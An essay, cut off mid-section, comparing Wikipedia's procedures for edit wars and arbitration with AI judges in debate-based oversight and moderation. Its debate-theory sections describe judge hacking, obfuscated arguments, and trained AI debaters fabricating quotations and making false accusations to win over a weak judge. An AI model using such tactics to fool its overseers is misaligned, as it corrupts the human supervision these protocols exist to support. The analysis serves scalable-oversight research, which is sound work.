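# What Wikipedia's Dispute Resolution Shows About AI Judges of Argument

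## How Wikipedia settles disputes and what an AI judge is asked to do

Volunteers write Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit. These editors often disagree, and they have built procedures for settling disputes about what articles should contain and how editors behave. English Wikipedia, the largest edition, has handled these disputes on public pages since 2002. Since December 2003 it has also had an Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that makes final decisions about conduct. Most of what editors have argued and decided is still public.

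An AI judge is a language model that decides which side of an argument is right, how good an argument is, or whether a contribution should count. AI safety researchers hope that such judges can help people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check, and website operators use language models to moderate what users post. In both jobs, the judge may encounter disruptive contributions, which hinder a discussion from reaching a sound result. Even a polite or correct comment can be disruptive. The judge can err by rejecting a legitimate contribution (a wrongful exclusion) or by letting a disruptive one count (a wrongful admission). Wikipedia's editors have risked both mistakes, and argued about them in public, for over twenty years, so their record is a natural place to look for evidence of how AI judges might fail.

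### The rules editors argue under

Verifiability requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. Wikipedia's disruptive editing guideline places the burden of evidence on whoever adds the information or wants to keep it.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires articles to represent significant published views fairly and in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view does not affect how much weight it gets. A view that almost nobody holds stays out of general articles even if an editor could prove it. Editors cannot vote to set NPOV aside.

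Editors apply these policies to a particular text by consensus. They discuss the text, and the strength of the reasons is supposed to matter more than the number of people on each side.

### One dispute, from first edit to request for comment

Suppose English Wikipedia has an article on a road bridge that fell into a river in 1974. The bridge and the two editors in this example, Marta and Colin, are fictional. The article attributes the collapse to corroded cables and cites the official inquiry and two engineering histories. Colin has read a memoir by the bridge's former maintenance chief, who blames a convoy of overloaded lorries. He replaces the sentence about corrosion with one about the lorries.

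Nobody has to approve Colin's edit. Marta sees it, thinks it makes the text worse, and reverts (undoes) it. At this stage, editors judge by the edit itself and the short summary that goes with it. Whoever edited last decides the text, but the next person can change it back. One such exchange is ordinary, and editors call the healthy version "bold, revert, discuss".

Marta and Colin skip the discussion and keep undoing each other's work, which makes it an edit war. Wikipedia's edit warring page sets a firm limit, called the three-revert rule. An editor may not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, whether or not they concern the same material. The limit applies to the person, so using a second account does not allow three more. A fourth revert just after the 24 hours end usually counts as edit warring too, and an editor can be edit warring without ever making four reverts.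 Exemptions include reverts of obvious vandalism and of poorly sourced contentious claims about living people.

Marta makes her fourth revert that evening. No software catches violations, so Colin reports her. An administrator (an editor who can block accounts and lock pages) blocks her for 24 hours, a common length for a first offence. Marta has the better sources, but being right is not a defence under the policy.

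When the block ends, the two move to the talk page, the discussion page that accompanies every article. They argue from sources and policy, and can settle the dispute here only by agreeing. Marta points out that the memoirist had a career to defend, and Colin replies that the memoirist was there. Almost every later step requires them to have tried the talk page first, and under Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, arguing only in edit summaries does not count.

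Since only two editors are involved, either can ask for a third opinion. A volunteer from outside the dispute then reads the discussion and gives a non-binding view. According to Wikipedia's page *Dispute resolution requests/Third opinion*, the person asking should frame the request around content even if the other editor's behaviour is also at issue. The volunteer suggests a typical solution under Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, which is to keep corrosion as the cause and add one sentence attributing the lorry theory to the memoir. Colin rejects this because he wants the lorry theory stated as fact.

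Marta then opens a request for comment (RfC), which invites other editors to give their views. A bot alerts editors who have signed up for such requests, and the discussion normally runs for 30 days, according to Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard FAQ. An uninvolved editor may then close it by weighing the arguments and writing down what the participants agreed. Nineteen editors comment on the bridge dispute. Most prefer the volunteer's compromise, and the closer finds a consensus for it.

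The closing also changes how Colin's persistence can be treated. Under the disruptive editing guideline, once impartial editors from outside the page have agreed, further disruption is grounds for a block. In the first week, Colin's view was one side of a content dispute. If he presses it in the same way after the RfC, his persistence becomes evidence about his conduct. He could then be blocked even if the nineteen editors were wrong about the bridge and he alone was right.

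The steps do not have to come in this order. Marta and Colin could have taken a narrow question, such as whether the memoir is a usable source, to a specialised noticeboard where editors who know the relevant policy give advice. They could also have gone to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where volunteers guide the parties towards a compromise. That board accepts only content disputes that the parties have already discussed at length and that are not still open in another forum.

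### When the dispute turns to conduct

Colin does not accept the result. For three months he puts the lorries back in the article about once a week. He is always polite, never comes near the three-revert limit, and answers each objection by pasting the same passage from the memoir.

A conduct ruling is about how someone behaved, and a content ruling is about what the text should say. The dispute resolution page has a test for telling the two kinds of dispute apart. A dispute is about conduct if no real disagreement would remain once the editor behaved properly, and about content if two editors cannot agree on the text. Colin's case involves both, because his reverting is a conduct problem, but he would still disagree with Marta if he stopped. Many real disputes are like this, and editors send the two parts to different places.

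Wikipedia's guideline defines disruptive editing as a *pattern* of editing that disrupts progress towards improving an article or building the encyclopedia. The pattern can exist without bad faith, and each edit in it may be harmless on its own. One form is tendentious editing, in which an editor keeps pursuing a point for an extended time despite opposition from others. Other signs include misrepresenting sources, demanding citations for text that already has them, and repeatedly ignoring other people's questions. The guideline covers gross, obvious and repeated violations, not subtle questions on which reasonable people may disagree. Editors may add a minority view if it is verifiable and they give it no more than its due weight.

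The guideline also describes how disruptive editors avoid detection. Some spread their edits over a long period, or over so many articles that no one person notices. Others keep to pages that few people watch, or to talk pages, where they can stop a discussion from concluding without editing the article. Some remain civil throughout. Someone who saw only one of Colin's edits would find nothing wrong with it, and any judge, human or machine, who receives contributions one at a time would have the same problem.

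Marta takes the matter to the administrators' noticeboard for incidents, the main board for complaints about behaviour. Her evidence is a set of diffs, links that each show what one edit changed. Under the guideline, her complaint should be within 250 to 500 words and stay away from the details of the article. Administrators will look at her record as well as Colin's, so her old block will come up. An administrator can warn or block Colin. The editors in the discussion can also impose a ban by consensus, either from one topic or from the whole site.

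Editors used the wider power in June 2026 against Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that the community banned him for canvassing, which means notifying selected people in order to sway a discussion. Sanger had been trying to start a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" and to change the rules on how articles represent viewpoints. According to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), the draft project broke no rules, but the way he recruited followers to support it did. Sanger denies canvassing. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reported that Sanger thought editors had punished the initiative and that he called the process a "kangaroo court". The accounts differ on whether editors were judging his conduct or using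 a conduct rule to judge content. A single case cannot settle this, because it doesn't show whether editors would have banned someone who recruited in the same way for a popular proposal.

Wikipedia's general sanctions page describes "contentious topics", which are subjects with a long history of trouble. On these topics, any uninvolved administrator may act alone to restrict an editor immediately, provided that the editor knew of the topic's special status. The restriction can be a block of up to a year, a topic ban or a limit on reverts.

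### Arbitration

Suppose the dispute spreads. A dozen editors on each side fight over forty articles about engineering disasters, and complaints fill the noticeboards for a year. One editor asks the Arbitration Committee to take the case. The editor must show that the parties have tried the other reasonable ways to resolve the dispute and that it is not about the content of an article.

An arbitration case resembles a trial only loosely. According to *Introduction to cases* in Wikipedia's guide to arbitration, there may be more than two sides, the parties represent themselves, and earlier cases set no binding precedent. Outsiders can propose solutions and comment on a draft decision before the arbitrators adopt it. A case often has an official scope, which the committee uses to decide what evidence to accept. Under Wikipedia's arbitration policy, in *Arbitration/Policy/Update and ratification*,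 the arbitrators decide by majority vote. They may look at every edit and log entry on the site, including deleted and hidden ones that ordinary editors can't see. If a party does not respond to statements about them, the committee may decide without their participation.

According to the same guide's *Proposed decision*, the decision has four parts: principles, findings of fact, remedies and enforcement. In the bridge case, the principles might restate the policy on edit warring. The findings would record, with diffs, that Colin reverted against consensus thirteen times and that Marta insulted him twice. The remedies might be a topic ban for Colin, a warning for Marta, and a limit of one revert a day on articles about bridges. The committee can go as far as banning someone from editing altogether.

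None of those remedies would settle why the bridge fell. The committee rules on conduct and leaves content to the community, so the sentence about corrosion goes back to the talk page, where the remaining editors can keep or change it. Editors can reopen the text whenever a better source appears, but Colin's ban stays until somebody lifts it. That holds even if a historian vindicates the memoir next year, because the committee never found that he was wrong about the lorries.

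Conduct and content are hard to separate when an editor is accused of misrepresenting a source. Misrepresentation counts as disruptive conduct, but an arbitrator can establish it only by reading the source and comparing it with the article, which already involves assessing some of the content.

### Which steps still exist in 2026

In 2014 editors shut down the type of RfC that dealt with individual users' conduct. Two early bodies, the informal Mediation Cabal and the Association of Members' Advocates, also no longer exist.

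Formal mediation ended in 2018. Pythoncoder (2018) reported in The Signpost that editors had agreed to close the Mediation Committee, which had been set up alongside the Arbitration Committee to help with content disputes. The winning argument was that RfCs had taken over the committee's purpose and served it better. The editor who closed the discussion considered both the level of support and the quality of the arguments, citing wide support for that view and finding many of the opposing comments not convincing enough given the rebuttals.

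Every step that Marta and Colin used still exists. Wikipedia's noticeboards page lists third opinion, RfC, the dispute resolution noticeboard, the incidents board and arbitration, along with boards for requesting a closer and for reporting violations of Wikipedia's policy on AI. Arbitration is in active use. Wikipedia's administrators' newsletter (2026) reported a case whose evidence phase closed on 15 April. An editor in a content dispute can get advice, a guided discussion or an open RfC, but no panel will issue a final ruling on the text.

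### Debate, consultancy and moderation by language model

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced debate as a way of overseeing AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People train AI systems by judging their answers, but at some point the answers may become too hard for people to judge unaided. The three researchers therefore proposed having a second AI system attack the answer.

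In the protocol, two AI systems receive the same question and give different answers. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The judge in the original proposal is a person; an AI judge is a language model that takes the person's place. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that telling the truth is a system's best strategy for winning.

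In the bridge example, the judge must decide whether corrosion or overloading caused the collapse, but has not read the inquiry's 600-page report. The first system argues for corrosion and quotes the report's finding that four of the six main cables had lost half their thickness. The second answers that, according to the same report, three lorries above the weight limit were on the span when it fell. The first replies that the engineers calculated, on page 212, that sound cables would have carried twice the weight of all three lorries. The judge now has to check one page instead of 600, and if the calculation is there, the first system wins.

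Irving, Christiano and Amodei also stated the idea mathematically. With one adviser, a judge who can carry out only short calculations can verify answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions have short proofs. With two debaters who both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. The judge can do this because the debaters pick out the one line of argument worth checking. The result also assumes that the judge makes no errors in checking that line. Real judges do make errors, and a debater can win by exploiting them instead of by being right, which is known as judge hacking.

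Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent responds. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it will be right only about half the time. If judges reach the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent's criticism is probably the reason. Later experiments have tested this, with mixed results.

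Neither protocol lets the judge remove a participant. The judge can disbelieve a debater, but both debaters speak until their turns run out. The experimenter also fixes the number of speakers and the length of their statements, so nobody can bring in friends, open a second account or keep pasting the same passage for three months.

Moderation is closer to what Wikipedia's administrators do. An operator gives a language model a set of rules and a post, and the model returns a decision, such as keeping the post, removing it or passing it to a person. Sometimes the operator also includes the surrounding thread. The model has the author's history only if the operator supplies it, though that history is most of the evidence for disruption as Wikipedia defines it.

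### Three questions for a judge

The bridge dispute raises three questions. The first is which answer is true, in this case whether corrosion or overloading brought the bridge down. The second is how good an argument is, such as whether the memoir supports what Colin concludes from it. The third is whether a contribution should count at all, which the incidents board decides when it considers banning Colin from the topic.

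Any combination of answers is possible. Colin might be right about the lorries but argue badly, or be wrong despite arguing well. He might also be right and argue well but still deserve the ban, because he has posted the same argument thirty times and nobody can finish a discussion.

In standard debate experiments, researchers test whether a judge can find the truth by choosing questions they already know the answers to and counting how often the judge picks the right one. In Wikipedia's conduct process, the question is mostly whether a contribution should count. An outsider can check whether a ban followed the rules or matched bans in similar cases, but there is no independent list of the people who deserved one. Evidence about one task therefore transfers poorly to the other. An AI judge might pick the true answer in nine debates out of ten and still be very bad at telling a stubborn editor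 with a fair point from one who is wasting everybody's time.

Wikipedia's content process lies somewhere between the two. An RfC closer weighs the quality of the arguments to decide which text the reliable sources support. Under NPOV, that text can differ from the truth when the sources are wrong or out of date.

Wikipedia usually handles disputes about content and complaints about behaviour in different places, with different people deciding each. Administrators close content complaints posted on the incidents board, and the Arbitration Committee declines disputes over the text of an article. A single prompt may give an AI judge the claim, the argument, the person's behaviour and an instruction to decide. Nothing in that arrangement stops the judge's opinion of the claim from affecting its opinion of the person.

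## What fairness requires of a judge who can exclude arguments

One familiar way for a judge to be unfair is to let its opinion of a claim affect its opinion of the person who made it. A judge can be free of one fault and still have others, so anyone checking an AI judge before letting it exclude contributions has to decide which faults to test for.

### Three tests of fairness

The equal-error test compares groups of contributors, such as newcomers and experienced editors. A judge passes if it excludes the same share of non-disruptive contributions from each group and admits the same share of disruptive ones. The test requires knowing which contributions were actually disruptive, which nobody knows for most of Wikipedia's record.

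The identity test changes only the author of a contribution. If the judge would ban Colin for making weekly reverts over three months, it should also ban a respected administrator who did the same. A tester can run this test by giving the judge two copies of the case with different names, without knowing the correct ruling.

The same-standard test compares how the judge treats the two sides of a question. If the judge discounts the memoir because its author had a career to defend, it should also check whether the engineers behind the official inquiry did too. A tester can write pairs of contributions that differ only in the side they support. A cruder check is to show the judge the same two arguments in the opposite order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts of one small language model and 12% to 15% of the verdicts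 of stronger ones.

Some changed verdicts are just noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives a way to separate the two. Let CR be the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees an identical case again, and RR the share that stay the same after an alteration that should make no difference. If the alteration itself sways the judge in a share b of cases, then

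CR − RR = b(2CR − 1).

Suppose a judge repeats its verdict 94% of the time on identical cases, but only 85% of the time when a name is changed. Then b is 0.09 divided by 0.88, or about 10%. A tester who skipped the repeats would have attributed all of the changed verdicts, 15% of the total, to the name.

A judge can pass one of the three tests and fail another. Imagine a judge that never sees names, so it passes the identity test. It has learned to associate badly formatted citations with disruption, and newcomers format citations badly, so it wrongly excludes 8% of newcomers' legitimate contributions but only 2% of everyone else's. The operator could equalise the error rates by being more lenient with newcomers, but then the same text would get a different verdict depending on who wrote it.

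The same-standard test can also conflict with equal error rates. A judge might require both sides to cite sources that it can read online in English. If most of the good evidence for one side is in Polish books, the judge will exclude more of that side's legitimate contributions, even though it applies the same rule to both.

Hiding the author in conduct cases also hides patterns of behavior. Each of Colin's edits is harmless on its own, and only his name connects them. The identity test should therefore swap the name but keep the history attached. However, the history may be unfair. If administrators used to block newcomers too readily, a judge that treats equal records equally will carry that unfairness into its own decisions.

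### When most exclusions are wrong

Error rates can be equal across groups and still be too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 contributions are disruptive, and that the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 45 disruptive contributions and about 48 others, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

| | Excluded | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
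| Disruptive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

The judge excludes 92.5 contributions on average, and 47.5 of those exclusions, just over half, are wrong. Its overall accuracy is nearly 95%, slightly lower than that of a judge that admitted everything. For nine in ten exclusions to be right at the same catch rate, the judge could flag only about 0.5% of legitimate contributions, rather than 5%.

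In a second group, where 20% of contributions are disruptive, the same judge correctly excludes 180 of every 1,000 contributions and wrongly excludes 40, so only 18% of its exclusions are wrong. The judge's error rates are the same in both groups, but its exclusions are much less reliable in the better-behaved one. An operator who wanted exclusions to be equally reliable in both groups would have to give up equal error rates.

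AI judges differ a great deal in how readily they flag things. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI auditors looked for solutions that reach the right answer to a science problem by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, so GPT-5.2 flagged at least 60 solutions that Claude did not.

The researchers also tried a checker that looks for mistakes in individual steps. Only about 42% of its flags were for real shortcuts, because a shortcut can be free of mistakes. A judge of conduct that mainly checks facts would have a similar weakness, since a disruptive contribution may contain no factual error.

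The acceptable number of wrongful exclusions depends on how much worse they are than wrongful admissions. Some old legal systems had voting rules that guarded more strongly against the worse error. According to *When consensus acquits*, the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, requires a majority of one to acquit but a majority of two to convict. A judge may also change a vote to acquittal but not to conviction. In disputes about money, where a wrong decision costs one party about as much as the other gains, a majority of one decides either way.

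### Why a good argument can be disruptive

A judge might try to avoid these problems by excluding bad arguments and keeping good ones. Argumentation researchers usually assess quality on three dimensions. Logical quality is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is how well the argument persuades its audience, for example through clear wording or the speaker's apparent credibility. Dialectical quality is whether the argument helps participants resolve their discussion, which includes answering their objections.

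Colin's argument from the memoir has some logical merit, because the man in charge of maintenance is a relevant witness. It is also clear and polite, but its dialectical quality is dreadful, because Colin answers every objection by pasting the same passage.

Disruption mostly concerns the dialectical dimension, but a contribution that is good on all three dimensions can still be disruptive. An editor might post a sound and responsive argument through five sockpuppets (extra accounts that hide that one person is speaking), or on forty talk pages at once. The problem is then the number of accounts or copies, which nobody can detect by reading the argument.

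But poor arguments are often legitimate. Suppose a newcomer writes that the article must be wrong because her father drove one of the lorries. She cites nothing, and her conclusion doesn't follow. Removing her comment because it is weak would still be a wrongful exclusion, since an editor can answer it in a sentence and it might prompt someone to look up the weighing records.

Judging the quality of arguments can also easily let bias in. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, who found that people's prior beliefs affected how good an everyday argument seemed more than its actual quality did. A judge with that tendency that excludes weak arguments will exclude more from the side it already disbelieves. Rhetorical skill can also sway a judge. Legal Futures reported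 in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* that two academics in Ireland found skilled advocates could talk AI judges into a verdict.

Some contributions to AI debates do look as if they should be struck. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters with a weak AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In one version, the critic routinely fabricated quotations from its opponent or falsely accused it of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. A judge with the power to strike arguments could remove the fabricated quotations if it recognised them. But that power would also make false accusations more rewarding, because a debater who convinced the judge of one could get the opponent's argument deleted.

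### How exclusion can decide a debate

As a second example with invented numbers, suppose the true side of a debate needs seven rebuttals, each answering a different objection, and loses if any one of them is excluded. The judge wrongly strikes each rebuttal with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that all seven survive is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the true side loses more than half of its debates before the judge weighs any arguments.

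This judge could pass all three tests of fairness, but its equal treatment would still favour whichever side can win with one unanswered objection. Suppose it also strikes the other side's seven objections at the same 10% rate, so the true side may have fewer to answer. The true side's chance of having every remaining objection answered rises only to about 52%.

The result depends on the assumptions. With a 10% rate of wrongful strikes, the true case would survive 97% of the time if any five of the seven rebuttals were enough, and 90% of the time if the judge struck either all seven or none. If all seven were necessary and each was struck independently, the judge would have to keep its rate of wrongful strikes to about 0.7% for the true case to survive 95% of the time. A 5% rate, which few people would consider dangerous, would lower survival to 70%.

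### What debate theory assumes about the judge

Theorists have tried to prove that honest debaters can win. The original result assumed that both debaters play perfectly. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can find, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Two debaters might argue over whether a very large number x is prime, when x is really the product of two large primes. Both can run a quick test that shows x is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying it would require factoring x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can respond to a challenge to any range by dividing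 it again.

Human debaters have exploited the same weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that debaters in OpenAI's earlier human studies could win by using obfuscation or ambiguous language. Such an argument is a disruptive contribution, but the judge cannot tell it apart from a long honest one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs a manageable amount of computation and the judge needs far less. The number of questions people must answer stays constant however long the argument gets.

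Under their definition of success, an honest defender of a true claim must have a probability of at least c of convincing the judge, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false and an honest opponent contests it, no defender may have a probability above s of convincing the judge. Here c must be above one half and s below it.

They treat human judgement as an oracle that returns an answer to any question. In one version the answers are partly random, but each is drawn independently, so repeating the debate averages out the noise. The oracle cannot be systematically wrong, because its judgements define what counts as correct.

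Writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking arguments into parts, but gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The protocol compares Bob's probabilities with human judgement only in the last round. Alice earns a reward in a round only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

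This removes most of the advantage of obfuscation. If Alice has hidden one false claim among q ranges, Bob can give every range a probability of 1/q of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't point to a probability that is badly wrong.

Bob can also sink an honest argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that honest provers can win only if their arguments are stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong; the authors published a correction in July 2026.)

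One example is the claim that most studies show that a drug works, when two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would produce a tie, which gives ρ = 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, because it cannot distinguish the two. It therefore excludes some true arguments in order to keep out false ones.

Both protocols rely on sound human judgement when a person finally checks something. In its sketch of a safety case based on debate, UK AISI lists "good human input" among the assumptions a developer would still have to defend.

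### Whether the guarantees survive a judge who can strike

Under the 2023 definition, the judge receives every message that either debater sent. A judge who deletes some of them is running a different protocol, so the proof does not apply. The damage depends on which messages the judge deletes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate a judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of about a million steps, that comes to 23 bits.

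The researchers also proved that the debaters can drop any round that the judge would never read in any version of the debate, without losing the guarantee. A judge who excludes arguments, by contrast, reads a message and then deletes it because of what it says. If the judge strikes Bob's pointer and treats his objection as if he had never made it, Alice wins with a false computation. Debate saves the judge work by concentrating the dispute on a few places, so one wrongful strike can reverse the verdict.

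An argument's stability gives it some protection against wrongful strikes, each of which can be treated as an error in one subclaim. A chain of necessary steps fails if the judge wrongly strikes any one of them. For example, an argument that needs all seven rebuttals has ρ = 7, so a 10% chance of losing each rebuttal allows up to a 70% chance of losing the case. Reasoning that adds up many independent pieces of evidence can tolerate some wrongful strikes. In the drug argument, the judge would have to strike half of the favourable studies, and none of the others, before the two sides were level.

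This reasoning extends the idea of stability beyond what Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved. A judge that excluded material in the last round could remove the comparison with human judgement that the honest prover depends on.

Strikes can also make the debaters unequal. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on checking a single AI system without an opponent, criticises debate for assuming that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Two copies of the same model start out equally able, but if the judge strikes more of one copy's arguments, that copy is in effect the weaker debater.

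UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers the closest theory to a judge with strikes. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overwrite the human judge's answers to a limited share ε of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors on any share ε of the questions. An operator could limit strikes similarly by allowing the judge only a few and accepting a conclusion only if it would hold no matter what the judge struck within that limit. That would protect against bad strikes, but it would also reject true conclusions that rest on one essential piece of evidence.

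The limit has to be a share of some set of questions, and the choice of set matters. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. UK AISI's post raises this problem, and a commenter added that ε is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. One reply suggested raising ε until the system stopped doing useful work, then lowering it a little. The resulting value would be a poor measure of how often the judge is wrong.

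### Systematic errors and diverse juries

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Random errors affect both sides and average out with repetition, but a systematic error recurs under the same conditions, so a debater can find it during training and use it repeatedly. If an AI judge reliably mistook long quotations from sources for padding, a dishonest debater could learn to raise objections that only a long quotation can answer.

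A jury could make it more likely that all seven rebuttals survive. Suppose three judges vote on each strike, each is wrong 10% of the time, and two votes are enough to strike. If their errors are independent, the jury wrongly strikes a rebuttal only 2.8% of the time, and all seven survive about 82% of the time, compared with 48% under a single judge. If the three judges always make the same errors, the figure stays at 48%.

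Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore ask for diverse judges, not just more of them. Carro and colleagues report that the three predict that when most of a jury shares a bias, majority voting will preserve the error and enlarging the jury won't help. Carro's team found the same in experiments with copies of one model.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlation between the errors of jurors from the same model ranged from about 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Juries that mixed model families under a shared prompt also did worse than they would have with independent errors. If the prompt they share describes disruption in a way that also fits newcomers, every juror may wrongly judge newcomers disruptive.

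An operator could require all three judges to agree before striking anything, in the spirit of the Mishnah's higher bar for conviction. If their errors were independent, the jury would then wrongly strike a rebuttal once in a thousand times, and all seven rebuttals would be kept more than 99% of the time. But if each judge recognises 90% of disruptive contributions, the jury would strike only 73% of them.

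## Large-scale records of edit wars and talk-page disputes

Measuring a judge's error rate, rather than assuming one, takes a large collection of real decisions. Wikipedia has such a collection because it keeps every version of every article, along with the talk pages where editors argue. Researchers have used these records for almost twenty years to find edit wars, compare whose edits survive and predict how disputes will end.

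### Finding edit wars

Nobody can read the histories of millions of articles, so researchers write programs that look for reverts. If version 12 of an article is identical to version 9, whoever saved version 12 has undone the edit that produced version 10. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, computed a short code from the text of each version and checked which codes matched. This method works in any language, but talk-page length is not a reliable measure of conflict across languages, because editors on some Wikipedias, such as the Hungarian one, rarely argue on talk pages.

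The number of reverts alone is a poor guide to conflict. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, began with 40 articles that they had sorted by hand. The one on Benjamin Franklin had about 1,800 reverts and the one on "Israel and the apartheid analogy" about 1,300, but only the second was seriously disputed. On a peaceful page, many reverts just remove vandalism. The team therefore designed a measure, M, that counts only mutual reverts, where two editors have each undone the other's work. It also gives more weight to fights between established editors:

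M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Nʳ is the number of edits the reverting editor has made to the article, Nᵈ is the number made by the editor whose work they undid, and min is the smaller of the two. The sum (Σ) covers every pair of mutual reverters except the pair with the highest value. E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts.

Suppose Priya and a newcomer called Tom have also joined the edit war over the bridge article, and three pairs of editors have reverted each other.

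| Pair | Edits to the article | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| Marta and Colin | 120 and 80 | 80 |
| Colin and Priya | 80 and 40 | 40 |
| Marta and Tom | 120 and 2 | 2 |

Marta and Colin have the highest value, so the formula leaves it out. The other two values add up to 42 and four editors took part, so M is 4 × 42 = 168. If only Marta and Colin had been fighting, M would have been zero. Sumi and colleagues wanted to exclude feuds between two people, but this means M would miss the original bridge dispute.

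To interpret M, the team classified random samples of 30 pages by hand at several values. At M = 50, 8 of the 30 pages were controversial. At 180, a little above the bridge article's score, half were controversial, and at 5,600 all but one were. The team estimated that English Wikipedia had about 24,000 controversial articles in November 2009, less than 1% of its 3 million, and called these candidates for serious conflict.

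That percentage is low partly because most articles are too short or too little edited to have edit wars. Yasseri and colleagues excluded articles with fewer than 1,000 characters or fewer than 100 edits, which left about 223,000 out of 3.2 million. Around 12,000 of those, or 5%, had an M above 1,000, and fewer than 100 had an M above one million.

Earlier researchers had counted the warning tags that editors put on disputed articles. On English Wikipedia, tag counts worked slightly better than M at the top of the ranking: all 30 of the most-tagged pages were controversial, compared with 28 of the 30 pages with the highest M. On Hungarian Wikipedia, all 30 of the pages with the highest M were controversial, compared with 24 of the 30 most-tagged. Tag counts also miss disputes that editors don't tag. The English articles on Gdańsk and euthanasia, for example, had significant edit wars but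 no tags.

### A newcomer with a sound objection

Sumi and colleagues used the smaller edit count because vandals rarely make many edits before an administrator bans them. A fight between a vandal and a veteran therefore adds very little to M. But a newcomer with a sound objection also has few edits, so their dispute with a veteran adds very little too.

Tom might have read the inquiry's report and found that the article misquotes it. His fight with Marta adds 2 to the sum because he has made 2 edits to the article. If he had made 60, the same fight would add 60, and M would be 400 instead of 168. If he had given up after Marta's first revert, they would not be mutual reverters, and M would be 120. Thirty newcomers could each correct the misquotation once, and Marta could remove every correction without raising M.

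A page can therefore have a low M because nobody disagrees, or because the people who disagreed have left. This matters little when M is used for its intended purpose, finding long fights between established editors. It would matter more if a developer trained an AI judge on low-M pages as examples of healthy discussion, since some of those pages would be peaceful only because one side had driven the other away.

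### Editors with allies

Whether an edit survives also depends on who the editor knows. In *Testing Coleman's Social-Norm Enforcement Mechanism*, Piskorski and Gorbatâi (2017) used Wikipedia to test the sociologist James Coleman's argument that people in close-knit groups break fewer norms because the group rewards members who punish offenders.

An earlier version of the study, a chapter in Gorbatâi's dissertation, illustrates the idea with three people. A gains $30 by breaking a rule, which costs B and C $30 each. Punishing A would cost B $35, so B doesn't do it. But C can thank B in a way that costs C only $20 and is worth $40 to B. This gives B a reason to punish A, which in turn gives A a reason to follow the rule.

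On Wikipedia, the researchers counted undoing someone's edit as breaking a norm, unless the undo removed profanity or restored an article that somebody had emptied. They counted it as punishment when a third editor restored the edit, and as a reward when someone later did the same for that third editor. They followed 30,272 editors, each with at least 25 edits, through 2005.

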